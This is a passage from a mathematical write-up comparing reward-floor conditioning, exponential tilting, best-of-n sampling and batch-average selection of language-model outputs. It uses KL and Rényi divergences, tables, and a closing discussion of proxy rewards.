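| 4 | 35% | 1.05 | 0.12 |
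| 5 | 20% | 1.61 | 0.57 |
| 6 | 10% | 2.30 | 1.31 |
| 7 | 3% | 3.51 | 2.44 |

The difference is about one nat in every row. At a floor of 8 it disappears, because the only way to average 8 is to score 8 every time. Meeting either requirement then takes a divergence of 4.61 nats.

### The same average reward

The first comparison favors the tilt, because requiring an average reward of 3 is a weaker constraint than requiring every reward to be at least 3. A stricter comparison uses a tilt with the same average reward as $P_t$. The tilt still has a smaller divergence from the base distribution. The difference equals the divergence of $P_t$ from the tilt, which is the gap formula without the overshoot term.

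For the exponential reward, the tilt with average 4 has $\lambda=3/4$ and a divergence of $3-\log 4=1.61$ nats, which is $\log 4=1.39$ nats less than that of $P_t$. But 53% of the tilt's outputs score below 3, compared with none under $P_t$, and 0.67% score above 20, compared with about 4 in 100 million under $P_t$.

The density ratios explain this pattern. The ratio for $P_t$ is 20.1 for every passing output and zero for the rest. The ratio for the tilt, $\tfrac14e^{3r/4}$, is positive everywhere and rises with the score, passing 20.1 at a score of 5.85. Scores from 3 to 5.85 are therefore more common under $P_t$, while scores below 3 and above 5.85 are more common under the tilt.

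The same three ranges appear for any reward when the two averages are equal, provided that the reference model sometimes misses the floor. The tilt has some probability below the floor, which lowers its average, so it must make up the difference with higher scores. Its density ratio overtakes that of $P_t$ at the score

$$m+\frac{\mathrm{KL}(P_t\Vert P)-\mathrm{KL}(Q_\lambda\Vert P)}{\lambda},$$

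where $m$ is the shared average. Economists would call the tilt a mean-preserving spread of $P_t$, since it has the same average but more probability at both ends. In the example, the standard deviation of the score is 1 under $P_t$ and 4 under the tilt.

### The same divergence

If the tilt also has a divergence of 3 nats, its average reward rises to 5.75, compared with 4 for $P_t$. No distribution within 3 nats has a higher average. But 41% of the tilt's outputs still score below 3, and 3.1% now score above 20.

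The two distributions have similar medians, 3.98 for the tilt and 3.69 for $P_t$, but their lowest scores differ much more. A tenth of the tilt's outputs score below 0.61, while the lowest tenth under $P_t$ score between 3 and 3.11. The tilt's higher average comes mainly from its top scores.

When the divergences are equal, the formula for the crossing score reduces to $m$, the tilt's average score, which is 5.75 here. Compared with $P_t$, the tilt makes outputs that score above 5.75 more common and outputs that score between the floor and 5.75 less common.

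The table shows the three comparisons, and repeats them for a standard normal reward with a floor of 2. The last column uses a high score suited to each reward, 20 for the exponential and 5 for the normal.

| Reward and distribution | Average | Cost (nats) | Below the floor | Above 20 or 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Exponential, floor 3** | | | | |
| Conditioned distribution | 4 | 3.00 | 0% | 0.000004% |
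| Tilt, average equal to the floor | 3 | 0.90 | 63% | 0.13% |
| Tilt, same average as $P_t$ | 4 | 1.61 | 53% | 0.67% |
| Tilt, same cost as $P_t$ | 5.75 | 3.00 | 41% | 3.1% |
| **Normal, floor 2** | | | | |
| Conditioned distribution | 2.37 | 3.78 | 0% | 0.0013% |
| Tilt, average equal to the floor | 2 | 2.00 | 50% | 0.13% |
| Tilt, same average as $P_t$ | 2.37 | 2.82 | 35% | 0.43% |
| Tilt, same cost as $P_t$ | 2.75 | 3.78 | 23% | 1.2% |

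Even the exponential tilt with the smallest divergence from the reference model, 0.90 nats, produces scores above 20 about 31,000 times as often as $P_t$ does at 3 nats. A smaller divergence therefore does not imply fewer extreme scores.

### The normal reward

For a standard normal reward, $\Lambda(\lambda)=\lambda^2/2$. Tilting shifts the bell curve up by $\lambda$ without changing its width, so a tilt with average $m$ has a relative entropy of $m^2/2$ nats from the original distribution. Conditioning removes the part of the curve below the floor, which leaves most scores just above it. With a floor of 2, the standard deviation is 0.34 under $P_t$ and 1 under every tilt.

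The differences are in the same direction as for the exponential reward but smaller. At equal averages, the tilt has a divergence 0.97 nats lower than $P_t$ and produces scores above 5 about 340 times as often. For the exponential reward, the corresponding factor for scores above 20 is 163,000.

The normal figures also apply to large batches. Suppose a developer draws a batch of outputs and keeps it only if its average score is at least two standard errors above the reference average. Balsubramani proves that for any reward that varies over a finite set of outputs, the relative entropy of this selection approaches 3.78 nats for the whole batch as batches grow. Of this, 2.82 nats come from the change in the distribution of individual outputs. The remaining 0.97 comes from the dependence that selection creates between outputs, since a low score in a kept batch makes high scores elsewhere in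 it more likely. The three numbers match the relative entropy of $P_t$, that of the tilt with the same average, and the difference between them.

### Higher floors

As the floor rises, the difference between the divergences of $P_t$ and the tilt shrinks relative to the divergences themselves, but the failure rate does not shrink in the same way. For the exponential reward at equal averages, $P_t$ has a divergence of $t$ nats, and the tilt's divergence is smaller by $\log(1+t)$. For the normal reward, Balsubramani's formulas imply that the difference also grows only logarithmically, while both divergences grow like $t^2/2$.

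| Reward | Floor | Cost of $P_t$ (nats) | Cost of the tilt with the same average (nats) | Tilted outputs below the floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 1 | 1.00 | 0.31 | 39% |
| Exponential | 3 | 3.00 | 1.61 | 53% |
| Exponential | 10 | 10.00 | 7.60 | 60% |
| Normal | 1 | 1.84 | 1.16 | 30% |
| Normal | 2 | 3.78 | 2.82 | 35% |
| Normal | 4 | 10.36 | 8.93 | 41% |

As the floor rises, the share of tilted outputs below it rises toward 63% for the exponential reward and 50% for the normal. The normal limit is 50% because half of a normal tilt's outputs score below their average, which equals the average of $P_t$ and approaches the floor. Two distributions with the same average and nearly the same divergence from the base distribution, in relative terms, can therefore still differ on about half of their outputs.

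### Using a strong tilt in place of a floor

A developer whose training method produces only tilts might try to imitate a floor by raising $\lambda$ until nearly every output passes. This can require a very large divergence. The table compares it with the smallest divergence that achieves the same pass rate, which comes from tilting on the yes-or-no feature $r\ge t$ instead of on the score.

| Outputs that must pass | Exponential, tilt on the score (nats) | Exponential, cheapest (nats) | Normal, tilt on the score (nats) | Normal, cheapest (nats) |
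|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 24.1 | 2.38 | 5.38 | 3.08 |
| 99% | 292 | 2.91 | 9.36 | 3.69 |
| 100% | impossible | 3.00 | impossible | 3.78 |

If scores are exponentially distributed, the tilted average must be almost 300 for 99% of them to reach a floor of 3. Tilting on the score gives the floor no special role, since it raises the odds of 4 over 3 by the same factor as the odds of 3 over 2. A tilt strong enough to make scores just below the floor rare therefore also makes scores just above it rare compared with much higher ones. If the requirement is a floor, the developer should put it into the reward before tilting.

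### The spread of the density ratio

The KL is the average log density ratio. It is 3 nats for both $P_t$ and the tilt with average 5.75, even though their log density ratios are very different, so someone who tracks only the KL during training could not tell the two distributions apart.

Under $P_t$ the log ratio is exactly 3 for every output. Under this tilt it is $0.826\,r-1.749$ for an output with score $r$, which is negative for scores below 2.1, equals 3 at the average score, and reaches 14.8 at a score of 20. The log ratio increases linearly with the score, so it has no upper limit if the reward is unbounded above.

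Yu defines the relative varentropy as the variance of the log density ratio under the new distribution. It is zero for any conditioned distribution. For a tilt, it is $\lambda^2$ times the variance of the reward under the tilt, because the log ratio is a linear function of the reward. The exponential tilt with average reward 4 has a relative entropy of 1.61 nats, but the standard deviation of its log ratio is 3 nats.

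For the exponential reward, the highest-scoring millionth of reference outputs score above 13.8. These outputs make up 3.2% of the outputs of the tilt with an average score of 4, and 9.0% for the tilt with a divergence of 3 nats from the reference model. Conditioning makes them 20 times as common as in the reference model, or one output in 50,000. The tilt is therefore much more vulnerable than conditioning if the highest scores come from errors in the reward.

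### Rényi divergences of the two distributions

For $P_t$ the Rényi divergence is $-\log p_t$ at every order $\alpha$, as the section on floors showed. For a tilt, substituting $Q_\lambda(x)/P(x)=e^{\lambda r(x)-\Lambda(\lambda)}$ into the definition gives

$$D_\alpha(Q_\lambda\Vert P)=\frac{1}{\alpha-1}\log\sum_x P(x)\,e^{\alpha\lambda r(x)-\alpha\Lambda(\lambda)}=\frac{\Lambda(\alpha\lambda)-\alpha\Lambda(\lambda)}{\alpha-1}.$$

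The second equality holds because the sum of $P(x)e^{\alpha\lambda r(x)}$ is, by definition, $e^{\Lambda(\alpha\lambda)}$. As $\alpha$ approaches 1, the formula approaches $\lambda\Lambda'(\lambda)-\Lambda(\lambda)$, the tilt's relative entropy. In *On Rényi and Tsallis entropies and divergences for exponential families*, Nielsen and Nock (2011) prove a more general formula for the divergence between any two tilts of the same distribution. The formula here is the case where the second tilt is $P$ itself.

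The divergence of order $\alpha$ depends on the log-moment function at $\alpha\lambda$ as well as at $\lambda$. For the exponential reward, $\Lambda$ is finite only below 1, so the divergence is infinite once $\alpha$ reaches $1/\lambda$. The tilt with average 4 has $\lambda=3/4$, so its divergence is infinite at every order from 4/3 upward. For stronger tilts the divergence becomes infinite at a lower order, which is about 1.21 for the tilt with a relative entropy of 3 nats. For the normal reward the divergence is $\alpha\lambda^2/2$, which matches the formula that van Erven and Harremoës list for two normal distributions with the same variance. It is finite at every finite order but grows without limit as the order increases.

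The next table gives the divergences, in nats, for the tilts with the same averages as $P_t$.

| Order | Exponential tilt, average 4 | Exponential $P_t$, floor 3 | Normal tilt, average 2.37 | Normal $P_t$, floor 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3.00 | 0 | 3.78 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 3.00 | 1.41 | 3.78 |
| 1 | 1.61 | 3.00 | 2.82 | 3.78 |
| 1.2 | 3.20 | 3.00 | 3.38 | 3.78 |
| 1.3 | 6.29 | 3.00 | 3.66 | 3.78 |
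| 2 | infinite | 3.00 | 5.63 | 3.78 |
| Infinity | infinite | 3.00 | infinite | 3.78 |

The tilt excludes no outputs, so its divergence at order 0 is zero. $P_t$ has the smaller maximum ratio, so its divergence at order infinity is lower. The tilt is therefore closer to the reference model up to a certain order, about 1.19 for the exponential reward and 1.34 for the normal, and $P_t$ is closer above it. Relative entropy is the divergence at order 1, not far below either value, so the tilt's advantage at equal averages depends on the choice of divergence.

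This choice also determines how well the divergence limits rare events. If an event has probability $\delta$ under $P$, applying the previous section's Hölder bound to a reward that is 1 when the event happens and 0 otherwise gives, for orders above 1,

$$Q(\text{event})\le \delta^{(\alpha-1)/\alpha}\,e^{(\alpha-1)D_\alpha(Q\Vert P)/\alpha}.$$

For $P_t$ we can let $\alpha$ go to infinity, which gives the bound $\delta/p_t$ from the section on floors. For the exponential tilt with average 4, only orders below 4/3 are available, so the power of $\delta$ stays below 1/4. No bound with a power above 1/4 is possible, because the highest-scoring fraction $\delta$ of reference outputs has probability exactly $\delta^{1/4}$ under this tilt. Reducing $\delta$ by a factor of 10,000 therefore reduces this probability by only a factor of ten.

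### Rewards with a maximum

When the reward has a largest value $r_{\max}$, every Rényi divergence of a tilt is finite, and the divergence of order infinity equals $\lambda r_{\max}-\Lambda(\lambda)$. The tilt can still have a much larger maximum ratio than $P_t$. In Grendar and Grendar's example with scores from 1 to 8, conditioning on a score of at least 4 gives an average score of 4.97.

| | $P_t$ with a floor of 4 | Tilt with the same average |
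|---|---|---|
| Relative entropy (nats) | 1.05 | 0.55 |
| Largest density ratio | 2.9 | 10.0 |
| Outputs that score below 4 | 0% | 24% |
| Outputs that score 8 (1% under $P$) | 2.9% | 10.0% |

The tilt's relative entropy is about half that of $P_t$, but the tilt makes the top score more than three times as common as $P_t$ does. For a real language model, the highest possible score is usually unknown, because it may belong to a text that no one has sampled. A developer can estimate the tilt's relative entropy from a moderate number of outputs and still know little about its largest ratio. For $P_t$, the relative entropy and the largest ratio depend only on $p_t$.

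### Requiring a floor and an average together

A developer can require both that every output score at least $t$ and that the average score be $m$, where $m$ is above the average of $P_t$. For any distribution $Q$ whose outputs all score at least $t$, $\mathrm{KL}(Q\Vert P)=\mathrm{KL}(Q\Vert P_t)-\log p_t$. The closest distribution to $P$ that meets both constraints is therefore the closest one to $P_t$ with average $m$. If a tilt of $P_t$ has that average, it is the solution.

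Romano (2026) shows in *The Reweighting Principle in Statistical Mechanics* that any reweighting of a distribution can be split into conditioning on the outputs that keep a positive weight and then redistributing probability among them. The total relative entropy is the sum of the relative entropies of these two steps. It comes entirely from the first step for $P_t$ and entirely from the second for a tilt of $P$.

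In the exponential example, imposing a floor of 3 and an average of 5.75 gives a divergence of 3.74 nats, with 3 from the floor and 0.74 from the tilt. The plain tilt reaches the same average with a divergence of 3 nats, so adding the floor increases it by only 0.74. The floor removes the 41% of outputs that would have scored below 3 and reduces the share above 20 from 3.1% to 0.2%, because very high scores no longer have to offset low ones.

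## When the two constraints give nearly the same distribution

The conditioned and tilted distributions are nearly the same when the required average reward approaches the highest reward the model can produce, or when the reward threshold applies to the average of many outputs instead of to each one. Best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ outputs and returns the one with the highest reward, lies between conditioning and tilting, and on long responses it can be close to a tilt.

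### An average at the maximum

If no output can score above $r_{\max}$, the average score equals $r_{\max}$ only if every output scores $r_{\max}$. The floor constraint and the mean constraint therefore allow exactly the same distributions when both are set at $r_{\max}$. The closest of these to the reference model is $P_*$, the reference model conditioned on the top score. For a pass-or-fail reward, $P_*$ is the reference model conditioned on success.

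No finite $\lambda$ produces $P_*$, but Dymetman describes how the tilts of a pass-or-fail reward approach it as $\lambda$ grows:

1. The probability of each output under $Q_\lambda$ converges to its probability under $P_*$.
2. The total variation distance between $Q_\lambda$ and $P_*$ converges to zero.
3. $\mathrm{KL}(P_*\Vert Q_\lambda)$ converges to zero.
4. $\mathrm{KL}(Q_\lambda\Vert P_*)$ is infinite at every finite $\lambda$.

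Kruszewski and colleagues proved the first two earlier, and the third appears to be new. The rates are simple because a tilt keeps the relative odds among successful outputs, so it differs from $P_*$ only in the probability it gives to failures. The total variation distance is the tilt's failure rate, and $\mathrm{KL}(P_*\Vert Q_\lambda)$ is minus the logarithm of its success rate.

| Success rate under $P$ | $\lambda$ | Failure rate under $Q_\lambda$ | $\mathrm{KL}(P_*\Vert Q_\lambda)$ (nats) | $\mathrm{KL}(Q_\lambda\Vert P_*)$ |
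|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 | 55% | 0.80 | infinite |
| 10% | 5 | 5.7% | 0.059 | infinite |
| 10% | 10 | 0.041% | 0.00041 | infinite |
| 0.1% | 5 | 87% | 2.05 | infinite |
| 0.1% | 10 | 4.3% | 0.044 | infinite |
| 0.1% | 15 | 0.031% | 0.00031 | infinite |

The last column is infinite because $Q_\lambda$ gives some probability to failures and $P_*$ gives them none. A single failed output proves that the source was not $P_*$, however rare failures are. In the third row, a set of 1,000 outputs from $Q_\lambda$ contains at least one failure about a third of the time. A developer who only needs typical outputs to succeed can treat the two distributions as the same, unless the application also requires a guarantee against failures. The infinite value also rules out one natural training objective, as the section on training explains.

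Dymetman extends all four statements to any bounded reward whose maximum has positive probability under $P$. The speed then depends on the gap $g$ between the highest score and the next highest. If $p_*$ is the probability of the top score under $P$, the odds that a tilted output misses it are at most

$$\frac{1-p_*}{p_*}\,e^{-\lambda g}.$$

Suppose scores are whole numbers and 1% of reference outputs reach the top score. Then $\lambda=9.2$ is enough for 99% of outputs from the tilted distribution to reach it. If the top two scores differ by only 0.01, the same bound gives $\lambda=919$.

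The limit may also be useless, because a learned reward model rarely gives two texts exactly the same score, so $P_*$ usually puts all its probability on a single text. As the previous section showed, a strong tilt is a poor substitute for a lower floor. In the earlier example, where A, B and C score 0, 1 and 2, a floor of 1 gives B a probability of 0.75 and C a probability of 0.25, while the tilts converge to always returning C.

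Clipping the reward at the floor solves this problem. Every passing output then has the same, highest score, so the tilts converge to $P_t$ as $\lambda$ grows. For the exponential reward with a floor of 3, making 99% of outputs pass takes 2.98 nats with the clipped reward, close to the minimum of 2.91, and 292 with the raw reward. The clipped tilt requires $\lambda=100$ because many failing outputs score just below 3, while a tilt on the yes-or-no feature $r\ge 3$ requires only $\lambda=7.5$.

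### A floor on the average of a batch

Suppose a developer draws $n$ independent outputs and keeps the batch only if its average reward is at least $m$, where $m$ is above the reference average. With $n=1$, this is ordinary conditioning with a floor of $m$. As $n$ grows, the distribution of a single output from a kept batch approaches the tilted distribution with average reward $m$, if that tilt exists. For large $n$, a floor on the batch average therefore has nearly the same effect on each output as a constraint on its mean reward.

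This result is the Gibbs conditioning principle. According to *Gibbs conditioning principle for log-concave independent random variables* (2025), Vasicek proved it for some specific constraint sets, Csiszár extended it to a wider class, and Dembo and Zeitouni later named it. Csiszár's version, in *Sanov property, generalized I-projection and a conditional limit theorem*, is the limit theorem used for the boundary case in the section on existence. Csiszár, Cover and Choi (1987) state in *Conditional Limit Theorems under Markov Conditioning* that any fixed number of outputs from the batch behave in the limit like independent draws from the I-projection. In Yu's version, the relative entropy of a single output with respect to the tilt goes to zero.

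The reason is an identity for whole batches. Let $B$ be the distribution of a kept batch, $\bar m$ its expected average, and $P^n$ and $Q_\lambda^n$ the distributions of $n$ independent draws from $P$ and $Q_\lambda$. Keeping a batch is a form of conditioning, so the relative entropy of $B$ with respect to $P^n$ is minus the log of the probability of keeping a batch. Splitting this at $Q_\lambda^n$, as in the proof for the tilted distribution, gives

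$$-\log\Pr(\text{keep})=n\,\mathrm{KL}(Q_\lambda\Vert P)+\mathrm{KL}(B\Vert Q_\lambda^n)+n\lambda(\bar m-m).$$

*Entropy, concentration, and learning* (2024) gives this identity without the last term, which vanishes if every kept batch averages exactly $m$. The left side divided by $n$ approaches $\mathrm{KL}(Q_\lambda\Vert P)$ for large batches, as shown in the section on mean constraints. The other two terms on the right are never negative, so each must go to zero when divided by $n$. The divergence of a single output's distribution from $Q_\lambda$ is at most $\mathrm{KL}(B\Vert Q_\lambda^n)/n$, so it also goes to zero.

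For the exponential reward with $n=100$ and $m=4$, the left side is 165.7 nats, of which 161.4 come from the first term on the right. The whole batch is about 3.3 nats from 100 independent tilted draws, so a single output is at most 0.033 nats from the tilt. Sampling this way is impractical because only about one batch in $10^{72}$ qualifies.

### The exponential reward with an average of exactly 4

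*A Gibbs Conditional theorem under extreme deviation* (2016) prefers to state the principle for batches whose average is exactly $m$. For the exponential reward, this version has a simple formula. Given their total, $n$ exponential scores are distributed like the pieces of a stick of that length broken at $n-1$ random points. If the average is 4, the stick has length $4n$, and the first piece is longer than $x$ only if all the breaks fall beyond $x$. The probability of this is

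$$\left(1-\frac{x}{4n}\right)^{n-1},$$

which approaches $e^{-x/4}$, the upper tail of the tilt with average 4.

| Batch size | One output scores below 3 | One output scores above 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0 |
| 2 | 37.5% | 0 |
| 10 | 50.4% | 0.0020 |
| 100 | 52.5% | 0.0062 |
| 1,000 | 52.7% | 0.0067 |
| Tilt with average 4 | 52.8% | 0.0067 |

As batches grow, the share of low scores approaches its value under the tilt faster than the share of high scores does. In a batch of ten the total is 40, so a score above 20 would take up more than half of it. Such a score is less than a third as likely as it is under the tilt.

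With a continuous reward, the average is exactly $m$ with probability zero, so rejection sampling cannot produce such a batch. Cattiaux and Gozlan (2002), in *Deviations lower bounds and conditional principles*, allow a tolerance around the target that shrinks as the batch grows. For sufficiently smooth rewards on a compact space of outputs, they prove that the joint distribution of a fixed number of outputs still converges in relative entropy to that of independent tilted draws, provided the tolerance does not shrink too fast.

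We can treat a response as the batch and its tokens as the draws. If the tokens are independent and the response's reward is their average score, conditioning long responses on a minimum reward gives individual tokens nearly the tilted distribution. Real tokens depend on earlier ones, and Csiszár, Cover and Choi prove a version for Markov chains, in which each element depends only on the one before. When they condition on the average score of adjacent pairs, the kept sequence behaves like the Markov chain that meets the constraint and has the smallest relative entropy per step with respect to the original. This describes positions far from both ends of the sequence. The first position can behave differently, even in simple examples.

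### Heavy tails and a single large score

The principle depends on many modest increases being more likely than one very large one. With the exponential reward, a batch of 100 averages at least 4 with probability $e^{-165.7}$. The chance that one output supplies the whole excess, while the other 99 keep their usual average of 1, is about $e^{-296}$. The excess is therefore much more likely to be spread over many outputs. If the average is exactly 4, the largest score has a mean of about 21, or 5% of the total.

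For the Pareto reward with upper tail $u^{-3}$ and average 1.5, the comparison is reversed. If 99 of the 100 outputs average 1.5, the remaining one must score at least about 251 for the batch to average 4. The probability that some output scores that high is about one in 160,000. The probability that two outputs each supply half of the excess is about one in 800 million, and spreading the excess over more outputs is even less likely.

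Armendáriz and Loulakis (2009), in *Conditional Distribution of Heavy Tailed Random Variables on Large Deviations*, prove the general result for a broad class of heavy-tailed distributions that includes the Pareto. Given a large enough total, all the outputs except the largest behave like independent draws from $P$. If the condition is that the total exceeds a level, the largest behaves like a separate draw from $P$ conditioned on exceeding a high threshold. An output chosen at random therefore behaves like a draw from a mixture with weight $1/n$ on that conditioned distribution and the rest on $P$. The section on existence used the same kind of mixture to reach a high average with almost no divergence.

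In the Pareto example, a random output from a kept batch of 100 scores above 20 about 1% of the time, almost always because it is the one huge output. In a kept batch of 10,000, the rate falls to about 0.02%, close to the reference rate of 0.0125%. The distribution of a single output therefore converges to the reference model's as batches grow, even though every kept batch averages at least 4.

With a smaller excess, both patterns can occur. *Collective vs. individual behaviour for sums of i.i.d. random variables* (2023) studies a class of heavy-tailed rewards and considers the ratio of the probability that one output alone supplies the excess to the total probability of the excess. If this ratio approaches $s$, in large batches the output with the largest reward supplies essentially all of the excess with probability $s$ and a negligible part otherwise.

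### Best-of-$n$ sampling

Let $F(r)$ be the probability that a reference output scores at most $r$, and suppose that ties have probability zero. Any of the $n$ draws can win, and an output with score $r$ wins if the other $n-1$ score lower. The density ratio of best-of-$n$ to the reference model is therefore

$$n\,F(r)^{n-1}.$$

The ratio rises with the score, as it does for a tilt, but never exceeds $n$. Conditioning has a similar limit, $1/p_t$.

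The relative entropy is the average of $\log n+(n-1)\log F$ over the winning outputs. The average of $\log F$ over these outputs is $-1/n$, so the relative entropy is $\log n-(n-1)/n$. Many papers use this formula for language models, which have finitely many outputs. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, prove that for such models it is only an upper bound. If no single output has a probability above $\delta$, the formula exceeds the true value by at most $2n(n-1)\delta$, so it is accurate for long, varied responses. It can be far too high when the model often repeats the same short answer.

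The table compares the three methods for the exponential reward at a relative entropy of about 3 nats.

| | Conditioning, floor 3 | Best of 54 | Tilt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward | 4.00 | 4.58 | 5.75 |
| Outputs below 3 | 0% | 6.3% | 41% |
| Outputs above 20 | 0.000004% | 0.00001% | 3.1% |
| Largest density ratio | 20.1 | 54 | no limit |

Best-of-$n$ lies between the other two in every row. Its upper tail is much closer to the conditioned distribution's, because best-of-$n$ cannot make any output more than 54 times as likely.

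Like conditioning, best-of-$n$ does not require a finite log-moment function. When the reward is Pareto with upper tail $u^{-2}$, no exponential tilt has a mean reward of 20, but the best of 127 draws does, with a relative entropy of 3.85 nats. Conditioning on a reward of at least 10 gives the same mean with a relative entropy of 4.61 nats.

### When best-of-$n$ is exactly a tilt

For a pass-or-fail reward, best-of-$n$ with random tie-breaking is an exponential tilt. It raises the success rate from $p$ to $1-(1-p)^n$ without changing the relative odds among successes or among failures. With a reference rate of 10%, the best of 22 draws succeeds 90.2% of the time, which matches the tilt with $\lambda=4.41$. As $n$ grows, best-of-$n$ converges to $P_*$. Beirami and colleagues give an example with a reference success rate of one half, where the relative entropy of best-of-$n$ from the reference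 never exceeds $\log 2$ (0.693 nats). The usual formula for this relative entropy gives 5.91 nats at $n=1{,}000$ and keeps growing with $n$.

When ties have probability zero, equality is much rarer. Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026), in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, find the exact condition for a single draw with $n\ge2$. Setting the two density ratios equal, $nF(r)^{n-1}=e^{\lambda r-\Lambda(\lambda)}$, and solving for $F$ gives

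$$F(r)=e^{\lambda(r-b)/(n-1)}\qquad\text{for } r\le b,$$

where $b$ is the highest possible reward. The shortfall $b-r$ must therefore have an exponential distribution, with average $(n-1)/\lambda$. If the average shortfall is 1, for example, the best of 10 draws is exactly the tilt with $\lambda=9$. Both reduce the average shortfall to 0.1, at a relative entropy of 1.40 nats.

Replacing any continuous reward $r$ with the logarithm of its percentile rank, $\log F(r)$, satisfies the condition, because $\log F(r)$ has a maximum of zero and its shortfall from that maximum is exponentially distributed. Best-of-$n$ is therefore always an exponential tilt on $\log F(r)$, with $\lambda=n-1$. It is a tilt on the original reward only when that reward is an affine function of $\log F(r)$.

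The equality is only approximate when there are finitely many outputs. Balasundaram and Rameshwar consider $d$ equally likely outputs with the rewards that would give equality in the continuous case. For $n\ge4$, the divergence of best-of-$n$ from the tilt is about $n/\bigl(8(n-2)d^2\bigr)$, which is 0.000016 nats for $n=10$ and $d=100$.

A standard normal reward doesn't meet the condition, but best-of-$n$ still comes fairly close to the tilt with the same relative entropy.

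| $n$ | Relative entropy (nats) | Average, best-of-$n$ | Average, tilt | Divergence of best-of-$n$ from the tilt (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 1.03 | 1.13 | 0.11 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.77 | 1.92 | 0.29 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 2.51 | 2.69 | 0.49 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 3.24 | 3.44 | 0.67 |

The average falls short of the best possible by 6% to 9%, which helps explain why best-of-$n$ does well in comparisons of reward against divergence. The two distributions nevertheless differ more as $n$ grows. Yang and colleagues found smaller differences in simulations with randomly generated models and rewards. With more than 1,000 possible outputs, the divergence stayed within 0.01 nats for every $n$ up to 1,000, and with fewer than ten outputs it stayed below 0.5 nats. Their rewards were logarithms of random probabilities, which may not resemble the scores of a learned reward model.

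### Long responses

Yang and colleagues also prove that the divergence of best-of-$n$ from the tilt, divided by the response length $\ell$, goes to zero as $\ell$ grows. They assume that a response consists of $\ell$ independent tokens from the same distribution, and that its reward is the sum of bounded token scores. They allow a relative entropy of $\delta$ nats per token and set $n=e^{\ell\delta}$, which keeps both methods within a budget of $\ell\delta$.

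As with batches, the probability that a reference response has an average reward of at least $s$ per token is roughly $e^{-\ell I(s)}$, where $I(s)$ is the smallest relative entropy per token that gives an average of $s$. The best of $e^{\ell\delta}$ responses therefore has an average reward close to the $s$ at which $I(s)=\delta$, which is also the tilt's average. As shown earlier, any model that stays within the budget and nearly matches the tilt's average reward must be close to the tilt.

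The tilt still keeps tokens independent, while best-of-$n$ makes them depend on each other, because a sample with one high-scoring token can be selected even if its other tokens score lower. In an example by Yang and colleagues, with two tokens and $n=2$, each token has the highest possible score 33.4% of the time. Both would have it 11.2% of the time if they were independent, but under best-of-2 both have it only 7.8% of the time.

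The theorem concerns the divergence per token, and the divergence between whole responses can still grow with length. Normally distributed token scores are unbounded, so the theorem doesn't cover them, but the divergence can be calculated directly. With $\delta=0.01$, responses of 691 tokens correspond to $n=1{,}000$, and the divergence of best-of-$n$ from the tilt is 0.77 nats. At 1,382 tokens, $n$ is a million and the divergence is 1.07 nats, although the divergence per token falls from 0.0011 to 0.0008 nats. The total grows because the rewards of tilted responses spread out as responses get longer, while the rewards of best-of-$n$ winners stay tightly clustered.

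The required $n$ also grows exponentially with response length. At 0.1 nats per token, a 500-token response would need about $5\times10^{21}$ draws. At that length, 1,000 draws allow only 0.014 nats per token.

Balasundaram and Rameshwar extend the theorem to models in which each token depends on a fixed number of earlier ones. The reward must be a sum of local scores, each depending on two successive contexts. A penalty for repeating recent words has this form, but a reward for a correct final answer does not. Under these assumptions, the tilt is a Markov process. It multiplies the probability of each step by the exponential of that step's score and a factor that accounts for the possible reward from later steps. With $n=e^{\ell\delta}$, the per-token divergence of best-of-$n$ from this tilt again goes to zero.

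A modern language model fits the Markov assumption only if each token may depend on as many earlier tokens as the context window holds. Most responses are shorter than that window, so we can't infer much about how close the two methods are in practice from a limit in which responses become much longer than the window.

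## Choosing a constraint when the reward is an imperfect measure

The reward usually stands in for something harder to measure. A learned reward model predicts human preferences, and a test suite checks only part of what a program should do. Let $v(x)$ be the true value of an output $x$ and $r(x)$ its proxy reward. Neither constraint involves $v$, but the choice between them can strongly affect how much $v$ improves.

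### True value depends only on the reward distribution

The density ratios of $P_t$ and $Q_\lambda$ depend on an output only through its reward, so two outputs with the same reward keep their relative odds. Among outputs with reward $u$, the mix of good and bad is therefore the same as under $P$. Let $g(u)$ be the average true value under $P$ of outputs with reward $u$. Then for either distribution, and also for best-of-$n$,

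$$\mathbb{E}_Q[v]=\mathbb{E}_Q[g(r)].$$

Suppose the reward is the sum of the true value and an error, and these are independent standard normals. On average, half of the reward $u$ comes from the true value, so $g(u)=u/2$, and a floor and a tilt with the same average reward also have the same average value. A floor at 2.83, two standard deviations above the mean, gives an average reward of 3.36 and an average value of 1.68. The tilt with the same averages has a relative entropy of 2.82 nats, compared with 3.78 for the floor. A tilt with a relative entropy of 3.78 nats has an average value of 1.94, so the tilt is the better choice here.

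The comparison changes if $g$ is curved. At equal average rewards, the tilt puts more probability than $P_t$ below the floor $t$ and above some higher score $s$, and less in between. If $g$ is concave, so that each extra point of reward adds less value than the one before, $P_t$ has at least as high an average value as the tilt. This is because the straight line through $g$ at $t$ and $s$ has the same average under both distributions, since their average rewards are equal. A concave $g$ lies on or above this line between $t$ and $s$ and on or below it elsewhere, so $P_t$ has more probability where $g$ exceeds the line and less where $g$ falls below it. If $g$ is convex, the same argument shows that the tilt has at least as high an average value.

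With a pass-or-fail reward, the choice of constraint has no effect on the mix of accepted outputs on any one prompt. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, describe the exact optimum of KL-regularised training as a filter under which, on each prompt, the same share of accepted answers is wrong at every penalty strength. If 5% of a prompt's accepted answers are wrong under $P$, then 5% are wrong under every tilt and under the conditioned distribution. The share can still change when we pool prompts, because some prompts' pass rates rise more than others'.

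Actual training can depart from this. Li and colleagues trained a small transformer on single-digit multiplication with a checker that accepted one wrong answer per prompt. Initially, 12.8% of accepted answers were wrong. After training, the share averaged 2.5% when each prompt had its own accepted wrong answer and 16.0% when all 64 prompts had the same one, though individual runs varied widely in the second case. Because the model uses the same parameters for all prompts, rejecting an answer on one prompt also makes it less likely on others, and accepting it makes it more likely.

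### Rare outputs that the reward overrates

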